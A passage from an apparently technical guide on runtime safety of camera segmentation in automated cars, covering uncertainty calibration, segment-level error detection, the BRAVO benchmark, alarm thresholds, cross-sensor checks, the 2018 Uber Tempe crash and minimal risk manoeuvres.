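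*Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues, 2026) shows how far easy pixels can distort the average. On brain scans, one correction method cut the ECE from 34 to 0.8 percent but raised the error from 9.6 to 21.6 percent on a measure that weights every confidence group equally. The team attributes this to easy background pixels dominating the ECE. On Cityscapes, a single network had an ECE of 6.3 percent, but 18.2 percent on a version that accounts for distance from object boundaries. This matters for distant people, because nearly all their pixels lie close to a boundary. More than half the pixels in the 43-by-13 rectangle around the person are within three pixels of its edge.

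A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show that confidence can single out errors. A module that gave every pixel a confidence of 0.95 and was right 95 percent of the time would have an ECE of zero, but a monitor couldn't use those scores to tell which pixels were wrong.

### Ways to estimate uncertainty, and what they cost

The estimate that needs the least extra computation is the softmax value, which the module already produces. Temperature scaling corrects it by dividing all raw scores by one number, T, before the softmax. A T of 2, for example, lowers the coat pixel's confidence for road from 0.53 to 0.44. The team picks the T that best fits a set of held-out images. Kirscher and colleagues used 50 images and found that results changed little beyond 25.

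Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number. This never changes which score is highest, so the class map that testers approved stays the same. More flexible corrections can change it. One that mixes the scores of different classes changed 3.8 percent of labels on Cityscapes, and more of those changes introduced errors than corrected them. But temperature scaling still uses only the differences between a pixel's scores, so the tyre pixel and the road pixel that had equal softmax values in the earlier example would have equal values at any temperature.

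Other methods collect several opinions and measure how much they disagree:

- An ensemble runs several networks trained from different random starts. A sub-ensemble saves time by sharing one encoder among several decoders.
- Dropout sampling runs one network repeatedly, each time with a random selection of its units switched off.
- Test-time augmentation runs one network on flipped and rescaled copies of the image.

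Evidential learning needs only one pass. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and its uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the sum of the total evidence and the number of classes. With 19 classes, the uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when the total evidence is 171.

*A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) compared these methods on Cityscapes, using one pretrained network and a data-centre graphics card. The last column gives the distance the town car travels while each method runs.

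| Method | mIoU | ECE | Wrong pixels in the more uncertain half | Time per image | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 76.6% | 0.95% | 76% | 59 ms | 0.8 m |
| Test-time augmentation | 76.8% | 1.76% | 81% | 203 ms | 2.8 m |
| Dropout sampling, 10 runs | 76.1% | 1.30% | 80% | 656 ms | 9.1 m |
| Sub-ensemble, 10 decoders | 74.4% | 0.65% | 92% | 315 ms | 4.4 m |
| Evidential learning | 70.8% | 4.97% | 51% | 73 ms | 1.0 m |

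The results in the fourth column are less impressive than they look, because a pixel counts as uncertain if its uncertainty is above the image's median, so flagging half of all pixels at random would catch 50 percent of the errors. Evidential learning was hardly better than chance. The sub-ensemble was clearly the best, but it takes three times as long as the town requirement allows for the whole class map, even on a much faster computer than a car is likely to have.

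The ranking also depends on the weather. In artificial rain, test-time augmentation had the lowest ECE, at 0.8 percent against 5.1 percent for a single pass. In artificial fog, its ECE was 7.5 percent, against 3.1 percent for a single pass. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *U-SEG*, found similar instability across 39 configurations, two datasets and three pretrained networks. Some configurations did much better than a single pass and others did worse, and no combination of dataset and network gave a repeatable gain. They also tried using earlier video frames to supply the extra predictions. This detected suddenly appearing objects very well, but partly because the experimenters had inserted those objects into the last frame only.

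A more basic limit of an ensemble is that its members can make the same mistake. If all ten were trained on the same images, they may all label a grey coat as road.

A learned error predictor is a separate model trained to recognise the module's mistakes. *UA-Net* (2026) describes one for images of nuclear fuel particles that correctly identified at least 92 percent of both wrong and right pixels, but its precision was low because wrong pixels are rare. If 1 percent of a million pixels are wrong, a predictor with 92 percent accuracy on both kinds flags 9,200 wrong pixels and 79,200 correct ones, so about nine in ten flags are mistaken. Error predictors also have to be trained on errors from images the module didn't train on, since the module makes too few errors on its own training images.

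### Judging whole segments

A monitor can also judge each predicted region as a whole. Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, introduced a method for this, later named MetaSeg. It works as follows:

1. Split the class map into segments, which are connected regions with the same label.
2. Calculate the uncertainty of each pixel, for example as one minus the highest softmax value plus the second highest. A pixel with values of 0.53 and 0.35 scores 0.82, and one with 0.99 and 0.005 scores 0.015.
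3. Average the uncertainty over each segment, separately for its interior and its boundary.
4. Add the segment's size, its predicted class and the ratio of its area to its boundary. Invented segments often have ragged outlines.
5. Feed these features to a simple classifier that predicts whether the segment overlaps anything real of its class.

On the Cityscapes validation images, the stronger of two networks produced 45,194 usable segments, of which 11,331 overlapped nothing real. The classifier correctly labeled 81.9 percent of all segments as real or false, but labeling every segment real would have been correct for 74.9 percent. A better summary is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen false segment as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen real one. The AUROC was 87.7 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

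At its default threshold, the classifier caught 6,851 false segments and missed 4,480. The published accuracy implies that it also rejected about 3,700 real ones. If the car deleted every rejected segment, some of the deleted segments would be people, so a rejection should lower the confidence assigned to a segment without removing it. The test for "real" is lenient, since a person segment passes if even one of its pixels overlaps an actual person.

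In *Time-Dynamic Estimates of the Reliability of Deep Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Maag, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2019) extended the method to video. Their software shifts each segment according to its recent movement, matches it to the segment it overlaps in the next frame, and gives the classifier the features from up to ten earlier frames. The AUROC reached 86.0 percent on scenes from a computer game and 88.7 percent on real German streets. Much of the gain came from a better classifier, and on the real streets the extra frames improved its results little. History matters most to the town car for small segments such as the person 40 metres ahead, but small segments tend to last for fewer frames. The average segment in the game scenes lasted 4.4 frames, against 19.9 for those with at least 1,000 interior pixels, and the person has about half that many pixels. *False Positive Detection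 and Prediction Quality Estimation for LiDAR Point Cloud Segmentation* (2021) applies the same approach to lidar.

None of these classifiers can flag a person for whom the module produced no segment. If the module labels the grey coat as road, the coat becomes part of the road segment, which does overlap real road. If that segment has 800,000 pixels with a mean uncertainty of 0.05, raising all 559 of the person's pixels to the maximum uncertainty of 1 would increase the mean by less than 0.001.

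Medical images show the same asymmetry. *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models* (2026) found that uncertainty was significantly better at exposing false tumours than missed ones. The missed tumours still showed raised uncertainty, which suggests that a monitor could search the road region for small clusters of uncertain pixels, much as the search described earlier looks for clusters of errors. This would help with a coat that scores 0.53 for road, but not with one that scores 0.99.

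The other remedy is to propose extra segments first and judge them afterwards. Chan and colleagues did this with their adjusted decision rule. *False Negative Reduction in Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift using Depth Estimation* (2022) takes its proposals from estimated depth instead and prunes the false ones with a MetaSeg classifier. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) uses depth for pruning, removing suspected obstacles that lie flush with the road, but this rule would also remove oil and ice. Depth is the more promising source of proposals for the person in the grey coat, because a person rises above the road surface whatever they are wearing. However, if the depth estimate comes from the same camera image, low contrast may make it unreliable too.

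### The BRAVO challenge

In 2024, the BRAVO challenge tested accuracy, confidence and unknown-object detection together. It is now a historical benchmark, but it remains the clearest demonstration that the three can move in different directions. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, describe six sets of images:

| Set | Content |
|---|---|
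| ACDC | Real fog, night, rain and snow |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | Real unknown objects |
| Synrain | 500 Cityscapes images with artificial drops on the lens |
| Synflare | 308 with artificial lens flare |
| Synobjs | 656 with inserted objects of 26 unknown kinds |
| Out-of-context | 329 with random backgrounds |

Entrants submitted a label and a confidence value for every pixel. Six measures covered known classes: mIoU, ECE and four that test whether low confidence identifies wrong labels. One of the four, the error-detection false-positive rate, is the share of mislabeled pixels that a monitor would accept if its threshold were set to accept 95 percent of correctly labeled ones. Three more measures tested whether low confidence identifies unknown objects. The ranking used the harmonic mean of the two groups, which gives more weight to the weaker result.

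The competition received nearly 100 submissions. The winning team, Kerssies and colleagues, scored 77.9, and the next team in the organisers' ranking scored 61.2. The winners fine-tuned DINOv2, a general image network trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, and added a linear decoder, which is about the simplest way to turn its features into class scores. Letting entrants train on up to seven datasets instead of Cityscapes alone didn't help, as the best score in that track was 62.6. Across all submissions, results for known classes and unknown objects were practically uncorrelated.

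The most useful comparison is between two decoders on the same large version of DINOv2, ViT-g. Mask2Former is a mask-based decoder of the kind described earlier.

| Measure | Linear decoder | Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| ECE | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Wrong pixels accepted along with 95% of right ones | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| Known pixels flagged along with 95% of unknown ones | 15.3% | 4.5% |

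Mask2Former has a slightly higher mIoU, but in a two-megapixel frame with 5 percent of its pixels wrong, a monitor would miss about 66,000 wrong pixels with it instead of 39,000. It is still the right choice for a buyer worried about lost tyres. Kerssies and colleagues do not explain its weak confidence on known classes.

Better calibration also did not guarantee better error detection. An ensemble of three networks had an ECE of 52.7 percent, among the worst in the challenge, but had the lowest error-detection false-positive rate in the published comparison, at 34.7 percent. A small network with an ECE of 1.7 percent accepted 54.2 percent of its wrong pixels.

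The benchmark is easier than real driving in one respect, because it leaves out pixels hidden by the brightest part of a flare. A car still has to avoid a person hidden there.

Later results follow the same pattern. *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (2025) removes the separate decoder and has the pretrained network predict the masks itself. On BRAVO's images, this network had a slightly lower mIoU than a Mask2Former network with similar pretraining (77.2 against 78.0 percent), but its confidence scores were significantly more reliable and it was more than three times as fast. The 2025 edition of the challenge, described in UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025), kept the six image sets and added a track for networks trained only on synthetic images. Smith and Ferrie, who had entered the 2024 challenge, did not find DINOv2 as dominant in their own experiments, although they had difficulty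 training it.

A specification therefore needs separate limits on the share of people the module misses, the share of those misses that pass without an alarm, and the share of unknown objects it fails to mark. A supplier must meet all three with the same version of the module. BRAVO's rules required a single confidence value for both errors and unknown objects, but a module in a car can output two scores, each with its own threshold.

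### Setting the monitor's threshold

A lower alarm threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The limits should count false alarms and people missed without an alarm, both per hour of driving, because a small share of pixels or frames can still mean many false alarms. BRAVO's operating point rejects 5 percent of correct pixels, or about 100,000 in every two-megapixel frame, and a car that reacted to each one could not drive normally. At ten frames a second, a false alarm in 0.1 percent of frames means up to 36 an hour.

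For the town car, suppose tests show that the module misses one person in 10,000 encounters. At ten encounters an hour, that is ten people in 10,000 hours. Suppose also that the other sensors fail to detect one in 1,000 of the people missed without an alarm. To stay within the budget of 10⁻⁷ failures an hour, the monitor may let at most one missed person in 10,000 hours pass silently, so it has to catch 90 percent of them. If the car responds to an alarm by slowing to 30 km/h, the manufacturer might accept one needless slowdown every two hours. With these invented test results, only one threshold meets both limits:

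| Alarm when the uncertainty score exceeds | Missed people caught | Missed silently per 10,000 hours | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 4 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 2 | 0.05 |
| **0.5** | **92%** | **0.8** | **0.4** |
| 0.3 | 97% | 0.3 | 6 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor raises about 4,000 false alarms and nine genuine ones in 10,000 hours. The car's response must therefore be mild enough to be acceptable when more than 400 alarms are false for each genuine one. If every alarm triggered an emergency stop, even the highest threshold would cause 100 needless stops in 10,000 hours, but the limit derived earlier is one. The manufacturer would then need a better monitor or a gentler response.

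On a wet road at 50 km/h, a monitor must react to an image taken at least 25.7 metres from the person for its alarm to come in time. The car travels another 1.4 metres for each extra frame the monitor waits for confirmation.

The share of misses that a monitor catches is hard to measure on the road because misses are rare. At one miss in 10,000 encounters, collecting 100 missed people takes about 100,000 hours of driving. Developers can provoke failures instead. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a monitor for a camera-based object detector in a driving simulator. The monitor checked whether the detector's confidence stayed above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames for any pedestrian within 30 metres. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector fell short of this requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. In the other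 two, the detector had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue.

The 94 percent catch rate applies only to the kind of failure the rule describes. The rule starts from an object the detector has classified as a pedestrian, so a person in a grey coat who never received that label wouldn't trigger it. The 100 ordinary runs produced no false alarms, which supports a true rate of at most 3.6 percent per run. If each run lasted one minute, that would still allow about two false alarms an hour, four times the town car's limit.

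The threshold also depends on conditions. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* reports that a change of dataset weakens both uncertainty-based filtering and conformal risk control, and calls for continuous monitoring and recalibration. The manufacturer should check both limits in each cell of the ODD. If a threshold of 0.5 flags 92 percent of the people the module misses by day but only 70 percent at dusk, the car needs a lower threshold at dusk. If that raises too many false alarms, the manufacturer has to restrict driving at dusk or rely on another sensor in those conditions.

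## Checking the output and responding to failure

A monitor catches only some of the module's errors, so the software that uses the class map to control the brakes has to check for the rest. Suppose the town car is travelling at 50 km/h when it takes an image with a person in its path 40 metres ahead. Before the car brakes, its software can check whether the class map is recent, whether the person's size and position are plausible, whether earlier images and the other sensors agree, and whether the planned path is clear.

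### Checks on a single class map

Each class map should carry a sequence number and the time the shutter opened. The receiving software discards any map that arrives more than 100 milliseconds after that time. It must also detect a frozen camera, which may keep sending the same image with new timestamps. Noise always makes two real images differ slightly, so an exact repeat points to a fault.

The planner must not treat a discarded map as an empty road. If it assumes that every area without a reported obstacle is free, it will stop accounting for a person on the road when the map is lost. It is safer to reuse the last valid map for a frame or two, corrected for the car's movement, and then mark the area as unknown.

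The system also needs timestamps to compare camera and lidar data. If the car turns at 20 degrees a second and the lidar scans the person 50 milliseconds after the camera's shutter, the lidar points land 17 pixels to one side of the person in the image. The person is only 13 pixels wide, so without a correction, the points that should confirm the detection fall on whatever is next to the person.

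The next check is geometric. A real person stands on a surface and has a plausible height. For the town car's camera, which is 1.4 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the formulas are

distance = 1,400 / (pixels from the horizon down to the feet)

height = distance × (height in pixels) / 1,000

If a region labelled "person" is 43 pixels tall and its base is 35 pixels below the horizon, the object is 40 metres away and 1.7 metres tall, which is a plausible height for a person. If the region were eight pixels tall in the same place, the object would be 32 centimetres tall. It could be a bag or the visible part of someone behind a parked car, so the software should relabel it as an unknown obstacle instead of deleting it. If the base doesn't touch any surface, the region may show a poster or a reflection.

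The formulas fail when the car tilts. Braking pushes the nose down, and a tilt of one degree moves the scene up by about 17 pixels in the image. The person's feet then appear about 18 pixels below the assumed horizon, so the computed distance doubles to 80 metres just as the car starts to brake. The software therefore needs either a measured tilt angle or a distance from the lidar.

### Checks across frames

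A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 centimetres between frames, so nobody in the open can vanish from one frame to the next. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports a simulation in which Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped detecting a pedestrian for a few frames. Apollo then replaced a path that allowed for the pedestrian with one that didn't. By the time it detected the pedestrian again, it could no longer avoid the collision. In another test, Apollo stopped for an obstacle that didn't exist.

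Tracking software can reduce the first problem by keeping an object for a while after its last detection, unless another sensor shows that the space is empty. In one of Yang and Wang's simulations, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the detector missed a nearby pedestrian in 12 consecutive frames. Their monitor raised an alarm because a tracked pedestrian had vanished without leaving the monitored area. However, keeping objects after their last detection also makes false detections last longer.

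Hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for switching on and off, reduces flicker. Suppose the person's score over five frames is 0.65, 0.45, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.62. With a single threshold of 0.5, the detection alternates between on and off from one frame to the next. If it switches on above 0.6 and off only below 0.3, it stays on throughout.

*LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a hysteresis filter on software that recognises situations such as a stopped school bus or an approaching ambulance. In 30 minutes of ordinary simulated driving, the filter cut the share of frames with a false alarm from 8.29 to 0.98 percent. At ten frames a second, that leaves about 350 such frames an hour. If each false alarm lasted one second, there would be about 35 an hour, or 70 times the one every two hours that the town car's manufacturer accepted for needless slowdowns. The paper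 does not compare how early the software warned of real hazards with and without the filter, so it is unclear whether the filter delays those warnings.

### How changing labels erased a pedestrian's movement

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h and was more than 100 metres away. Its software then kept changing her class:

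| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown in turn | Along the next lane and stationary in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
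| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the class changed, the software predicted a path without using the object's earlier positions, so the prediction did not reflect the woman's steady movement across the road. It also predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was.

Speed estimates are less accurate when they use only a few frames. If each measured position is typically off by 10 centimetres and frames are a tenth of a second apart, the error in speed is about 1.4 metres per second with two frames, which is as large as walking speed, and about 0.11 metres per second with ten.

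The car had time to stop. It was about 48 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact, and stopping takes about 40 metres with the town car's delays and the Uber car's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared.

When the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The software also limited how fast deceleration could increase, to 5 metres per second cubed, so reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds. By a simple calculation from the recorded speeds, braking immediately within that limit would have reduced the impact speed only from 63 to about 56 km/h. With the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted afterwards, the impact speed would have been below 40 km/h.

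The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have acted as a separate check, but the car was designed to turn it off during automated driving. After the crash, Uber kept it active and moved Uber's radars to another frequency to prevent interference. Uber also removed the one-second pause and changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed and to account for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crossing. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

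A segmentation module can cause the same problem if its label for a distant person switches between person, rider and car. The tracking software should match objects by position and movement, and treat a new label as new information about the same object. Testers can check this by replaying a recorded encounter with randomly swapped obstacle labels. The swaps may change the prediction of what the object will do next, but they must not change its measured speed and direction.

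### What to do when channels disagree

A channel is one path from a sensor to information about obstacles or free space, such as camera segmentation or lidar geometry. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) describes how Apollo's camera, radar and lidar channels each detect, classify and track obstacles before a probabilistic method merges their results. Checks for disagreement between channels have to run before this merging, because the merged list may no longer show that one channel detected something the others missed.

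Lidar gives the clearest evidence about the person at 40 metres. A fairly dense lidar, with beams 0.2 degrees apart vertically and 0.14 degrees apart horizontally, returns about 60 points from someone that size. If the module labels the corresponding pixels as road, either the module or the lidar must be wrong. Radar measures how fast an object approaches, which helps less with someone crossing at right angles. A map can show a kerb or wall where the module has labelled road, but it doesn't show people and it goes out of date.

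The car needs a rule for acting on a conflict, and each common rule creates its own hazard:

| Rule | Hazard |
|---|---|
| Treat the space as occupied if any channel reports an obstacle | The car brakes for every channel's ghosts |
| Take a majority vote among three channels | Two channels with the same weakness outvote the one that is right |
| Weigh each channel by its confidence | One overconfident channel overrules the others |

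Suppose the module gives the grey coat a 1 percent probability of being an obstacle, and the lidar channel gives it 90 percent. If the merging software starts from even odds and treats the channels as independent, it multiplies odds of 1 to 99 by odds of 9 to 1 and gets a probability of 8 percent. A planner that brakes only above 50 percent would drive on, although the cost rule derived earlier justifies braking at 0.2 percent.

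Majority voting among three channels misses more people than a system in which either of two channels can trigger braking alone. If each channel independently misses one person in 10,000, at least two of the three miss the same person in about 3 of every 100 million encounters, which is three times the allowed rate. The two-channel system would miss about 1 in 100 million, which just meets the limit.

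If any channel can trigger emergency braking, false alarms become the main problem. With two channels and a limit of one needless emergency stop per 10,000 hours, each channel may cause only one per 20,000 hours. Requiring both channels to agree would remove most false alarms, but a miss by either channel would then prevent the emergency stop, and the miss rate would rise to about one in 5,000.

A staged rule is a reasonable compromise. The car slows down as soon as one channel reports an obstacle. It starts emergency braking if a second channel confirms the obstacle, or if the first keeps reporting it in a plausible place for several more frames. The extra frames filter out brief false detections while still allowing emergency braking for an obstacle that only one channel detects.

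### Two channels and the 10⁻⁸ budget

The hazard derivation allowed perception as a whole to miss one person in 10⁸ encounters. If the camera and lidar channels each miss one in 10⁴, and the misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same person is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁸. This meets the limit exactly, provided either channel alone can make the car brake.

If the misses are correlated, the joint miss rate is

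p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is each channel's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses. For a p of 10⁻⁴:

| Correlation r | Joint miss rate | Multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 |
| 0.60 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6,000 |

When p is this small, r is almost equal to the share of people missed by one channel that the other also misses. A correlation of 0.01 means that the lidar misses about one in 100 of the people the camera misses, which exceeds the budget a hundredfold.

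Conditions that degrade both channels are enough to produce such a correlation. Suppose both channels work perfectly except in heavy rain, which accounts for 1 percent of encounters, and each then misses one person in 100. Each channel's overall miss rate is 10⁻⁴. Even if the misses are independent during the rain, the rate at which both channels miss the same person is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁶.

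Measured correlations can be much higher. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help …?*, trained image classifiers and counted how often they failed on the same images. Even for the most diverse networks, which differed in training data, design and starting weights, failures had a correlation close to 0.60. They could train networks to make uncorrelated mistakes, but this made the individual networks less accurate.

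The images were small pictures of characters and everyday objects, so 0.60 is not an estimate for a car's camera and lidar. In the experiment closest to using separate sensors, the team gave each network a different view of three-dimensional digits. This reduced the correlation more effectively than the other methods, but not enough to gain the full benefit of independence. A camera and lidar differ more than two views of a digit, but a manufacturer still has to measure their correlation.

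To show with 95 percent confidence that the lidar misses no more than one in 10,000 of the people the camera misses, testers need about 30,000 camera misses, all of them caught by the lidar. At one camera miss per 10,000 encounters, that requires 300 million encounters, as many as it would take to test the sensors' combined miss budget directly. Redundancy makes the car safer, but it reduces the testing only if other evidence supports the assumption that the sensors fail independently. That evidence can include physical reasons why the sensors fail differently and tests that provoke failures in each ODD condition.

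The monitor's threshold was also based on such an assumption, that the other sensors miss only one in 1,000 of the people the module misses without an alarm. If they actually miss one in 100, the monitor has to catch 99 percent of the module's misses instead of 90.

### A simple checker that can overrule a complex system

One way to make a second channel more trustworthy is to keep it simple enough to analyse. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, combine Apollo with a lidar-based checker that uses no neural network. The checker works as follows:

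1. In each vertical column of lidar points, treat the lowest point as road and calculate the slope from each point to the next.
2. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, treat that point and the ones above it as an obstacle.
3. Compare the obstacles with Apollo's list of objects.
4. If an obstacle is missing from the list and the car could hit it within the time it needs to stop, apply the brakes.

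The checker doesn't classify anything, because a car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is. Its rules are purely geometric, so engineers can calculate how tall an object must be for the checker to detect it at a given distance. From that distance they can calculate a maximum safe speed:

v = √((a × L)² + 2 × a × D) − a × L

Here a is the deceleration, L the total delay and D the distance available for stopping. The published formula has the last term inside the root, but the paper's derivation puts it outside.

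With a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 10 milliseconds, the limit in the team's simulation is 17.7 metres per second, or 64 km/h. This implies a stopping distance of about 21 metres. The simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres, but its beams are so far apart that the checker is certain to detect the back of a car only at short range. With the denser lidar in a public Waymo dataset, the calculated minimum height stays below half a metre out to 75 metres.

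The 10-millisecond figure is also optimistic, because the checker's computation took up to 48 milliseconds. Waiting for a lidar scan and for brake pressure could add 300 more. If the total delay is 350 milliseconds, the road is wet and the car keeps a two-metre margin, the same lidar would limit the town car to about 48 km/h.

Bansal and colleagues ran 2,400 simulations with a vehicle in the car's path. In some, they removed that vehicle from Apollo's output. At speeds below the limit, the checker then avoided collisions as reliably as a car that braked from the start.

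They also tested the checker on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo dataset. These scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles with a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. The team inspected them and counted none as real misses, attributing 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to a vehicle that the checker had split in two. Even if all 7,565 obstacles were separate encounters, this result would show only that the miss rate is below 0.04 percent, and it shows less than that because many were the same objects in successive frames. The geometric analysis is therefore stronger evidence than the count.

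That analysis covers only solid, stationary obstacles and assumes that the data are always fresh and valid, which is why the timestamp check has to come first. Fog, rain and very dark or reflective surfaces can invalidate it. By the team's rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The proof also leaves out the steps that remove false obstacles, so it sets no limit on needless braking.

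The comparison with Apollo's list leaves another gap, because the checker releases the brakes once the complex system lists the object, even if the car then hits it. The team accepts this because hitting the object may be justified, for example when hitting a deer avoids a worse collision. But Uber's software had listed the pedestrian and predicted the wrong path for her, so this kind of checker would probably not have braked.

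An independent check of the planned path can close this gap. It moves the car's outline along the path and tests whether the car can stop before it reaches any raised lidar points, whatever the object list contains. Waymo uses a separate onboard layer to check every proposed trajectory, which suggests that such checks are practical.

Moving people make the check harder. Bansal and colleagues consider every place an obstacle could reach before the car stops. A pedestrian who accelerates at 2 metres per second squared covers about five metres in the 2.3 seconds the town car needs to brake on a wet road. If the car allowed for all such movements, it would brake for most people on the pavement. The manufacturer therefore has to choose a less cautious assumption, for example that people on the pavement keep their current speed and direction, and then lower the car's speed where that assumption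 is unsafe.

### The time from error to action

The checks have to fit into the time the car has left. At 50 km/h on a wet road, the town car uses its distance like this:

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| From the shutter to the planner's output, including all checks | 0.35 s | 4.9 m |
| Two more frames to confirm the obstacle | 0.20 s | 2.8 m |
| Build-up of brake pressure | 0.20 s | 2.8 m |
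| Braking at 6 m/s² | 2.3 s | 16.1 m |
| Margin in front of the person | – | 2.0 m |
| Total | 3.1 s | 28.5 m |

If the person steps out 40 metres ahead, the car has 11.5 metres beyond its stopping distance, or about 0.8 seconds. Within that time, the module has to recover from any error or another channel has to take over. If a lidar checker with a total delay of 350 milliseconds triggers braking on its first detection, the car needs only 23 metres to stop, which leaves about 1.2 seconds.

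The vision-language observer that Runwal and colleagues tested is too slow for this. It takes half a second to compute, which is most of the 0.8 seconds, and they recommend waiting for several alarms in a row before acting. In the video test a new window started every two seconds, so the car would travel another 28 metres while waiting for a second alarm.

The observer also missed the team's own safety goals, which were for at least 80 percent of alarms to be genuine and for the observer to detect at least 90 percent of hazards. On video, 37.8 percent of alarms were genuine, and the observer detected 77.3 percent of hazards. The team counts the first goal as met because 82.8 percent of alarms were genuine on still images of road damage, but that result comes from the compressed version that the team says must not be used on video. If ordinary driving produced false alarms as often as the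 normal clips did, there would be about 840 an hour.

### Matching the response to the evidence

The car's response should depend on how strong the evidence is and how much time remains. Yang and Wang distinguish between driving on with reduced performance, switching to a backup component, and moving to a minimal-risk state. For the town car, the options might be:

| Response | When to use it | Main hazard |
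|---|---|---|
| Slow to 30 km/h | One channel reports a possible obstacle, or the monitor raises an alarm | Frequent needless slowing |
| Widen the margins around obstacles | An object's edge or position is uncertain | No passable route in a narrow street |
| Hand over to the driver | The car is approaching the edge of its ODD | The driver isn't ready |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | A sensor or computer has failed for good | A stationary car in traffic |
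| Emergency braking | A confirmed obstacle is in the path | A collision from behind |

Slowing down early gives the system more time to check an alarm. If the alarm is based on an image taken 40 metres from the person and the car then brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared, the last useful image is taken about 21 metres from the person instead of 25.7. The sensors can then capture about four more frames, which the staged rule can use to test an obstacle that only one channel detects.

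Wider margins leave less room to drive. In a lane three metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide has 60 centimetres on each side. If the planner adds a one-metre margin around a parked car whose segmentation is uncertain at the edge of the lane, it has to leave the lane or stop.

A learned driving policy could choose how to respond to a failure, but the evidence for this is weak. In the experiment by Grabowsky and colleagues, a simulated car that received information about vehicles missing from its map drove less defensively than one that did not. It braked less often and kept an average of 29 metres from the car in front, instead of 38. When different vehicles disappeared from the map at changing times, it completed 33 percent of its test drives, compared with 58 percent for the other car. Its drives were shorter on average, partly because more of them ended early.

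Each figure comes from a single trained policy and 60 test drives, so luck in training may explain some of the difference. Still, the information did not help the car complete more drives, even though it was always correct. Until better results exist, the manufacturer should set fixed rules for how the car responds to uncertainty and test any learned policy within those rules.

Handing over to a driver works only when the problem is predictable. If a driver needs five seconds to understand the situation and take control, the town car travels 69 metres in that time, so it has to respond to a person 40 metres ahead without the driver. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. The operator had been looking down at her phone and took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

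### Stopping in traffic

A minimal risk manoeuvre brings the car to a stable, low-risk state when it can't continue normally. This usually means stopping, but a sudden stop can be more dangerous than the fault that caused it. Suppose another car follows the town car at 50 km/h with a gap of one second, or 13.9 metres, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake at 6 metres per second squared, the following car hits the town car. With the following driver still braking at that rate, the cars avoid a collision only if the town car brakes at no more than about 4.2 metres per second squared.

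The manufacturer could therefore limit braking to 4 metres per second squared for sensor faults and unconfirmed obstacles. At that rate the car needs about 24 metres to stop once the brakes are fully applied, compared with 16 metres in an emergency stop. Harder braking is justified when a collision with a person is likely, even if another car is close behind.

Where the car stops also matters, because stopping just after a bend, on tram tracks or in the middle of a junction creates a new hazard and may block an ambulance. If the remaining sensors allow it, the car should continue slowly to a parking space or the edge of the road. After a camera failure, for example, it could use lidar and a map to drive to the kerb at 10 km/h. The design must reserve enough sensors, computing power and electrical power for this manoeuvre, because the fault that triggers it may disable some of the equipment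 it requires.

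## Gathering test evidence

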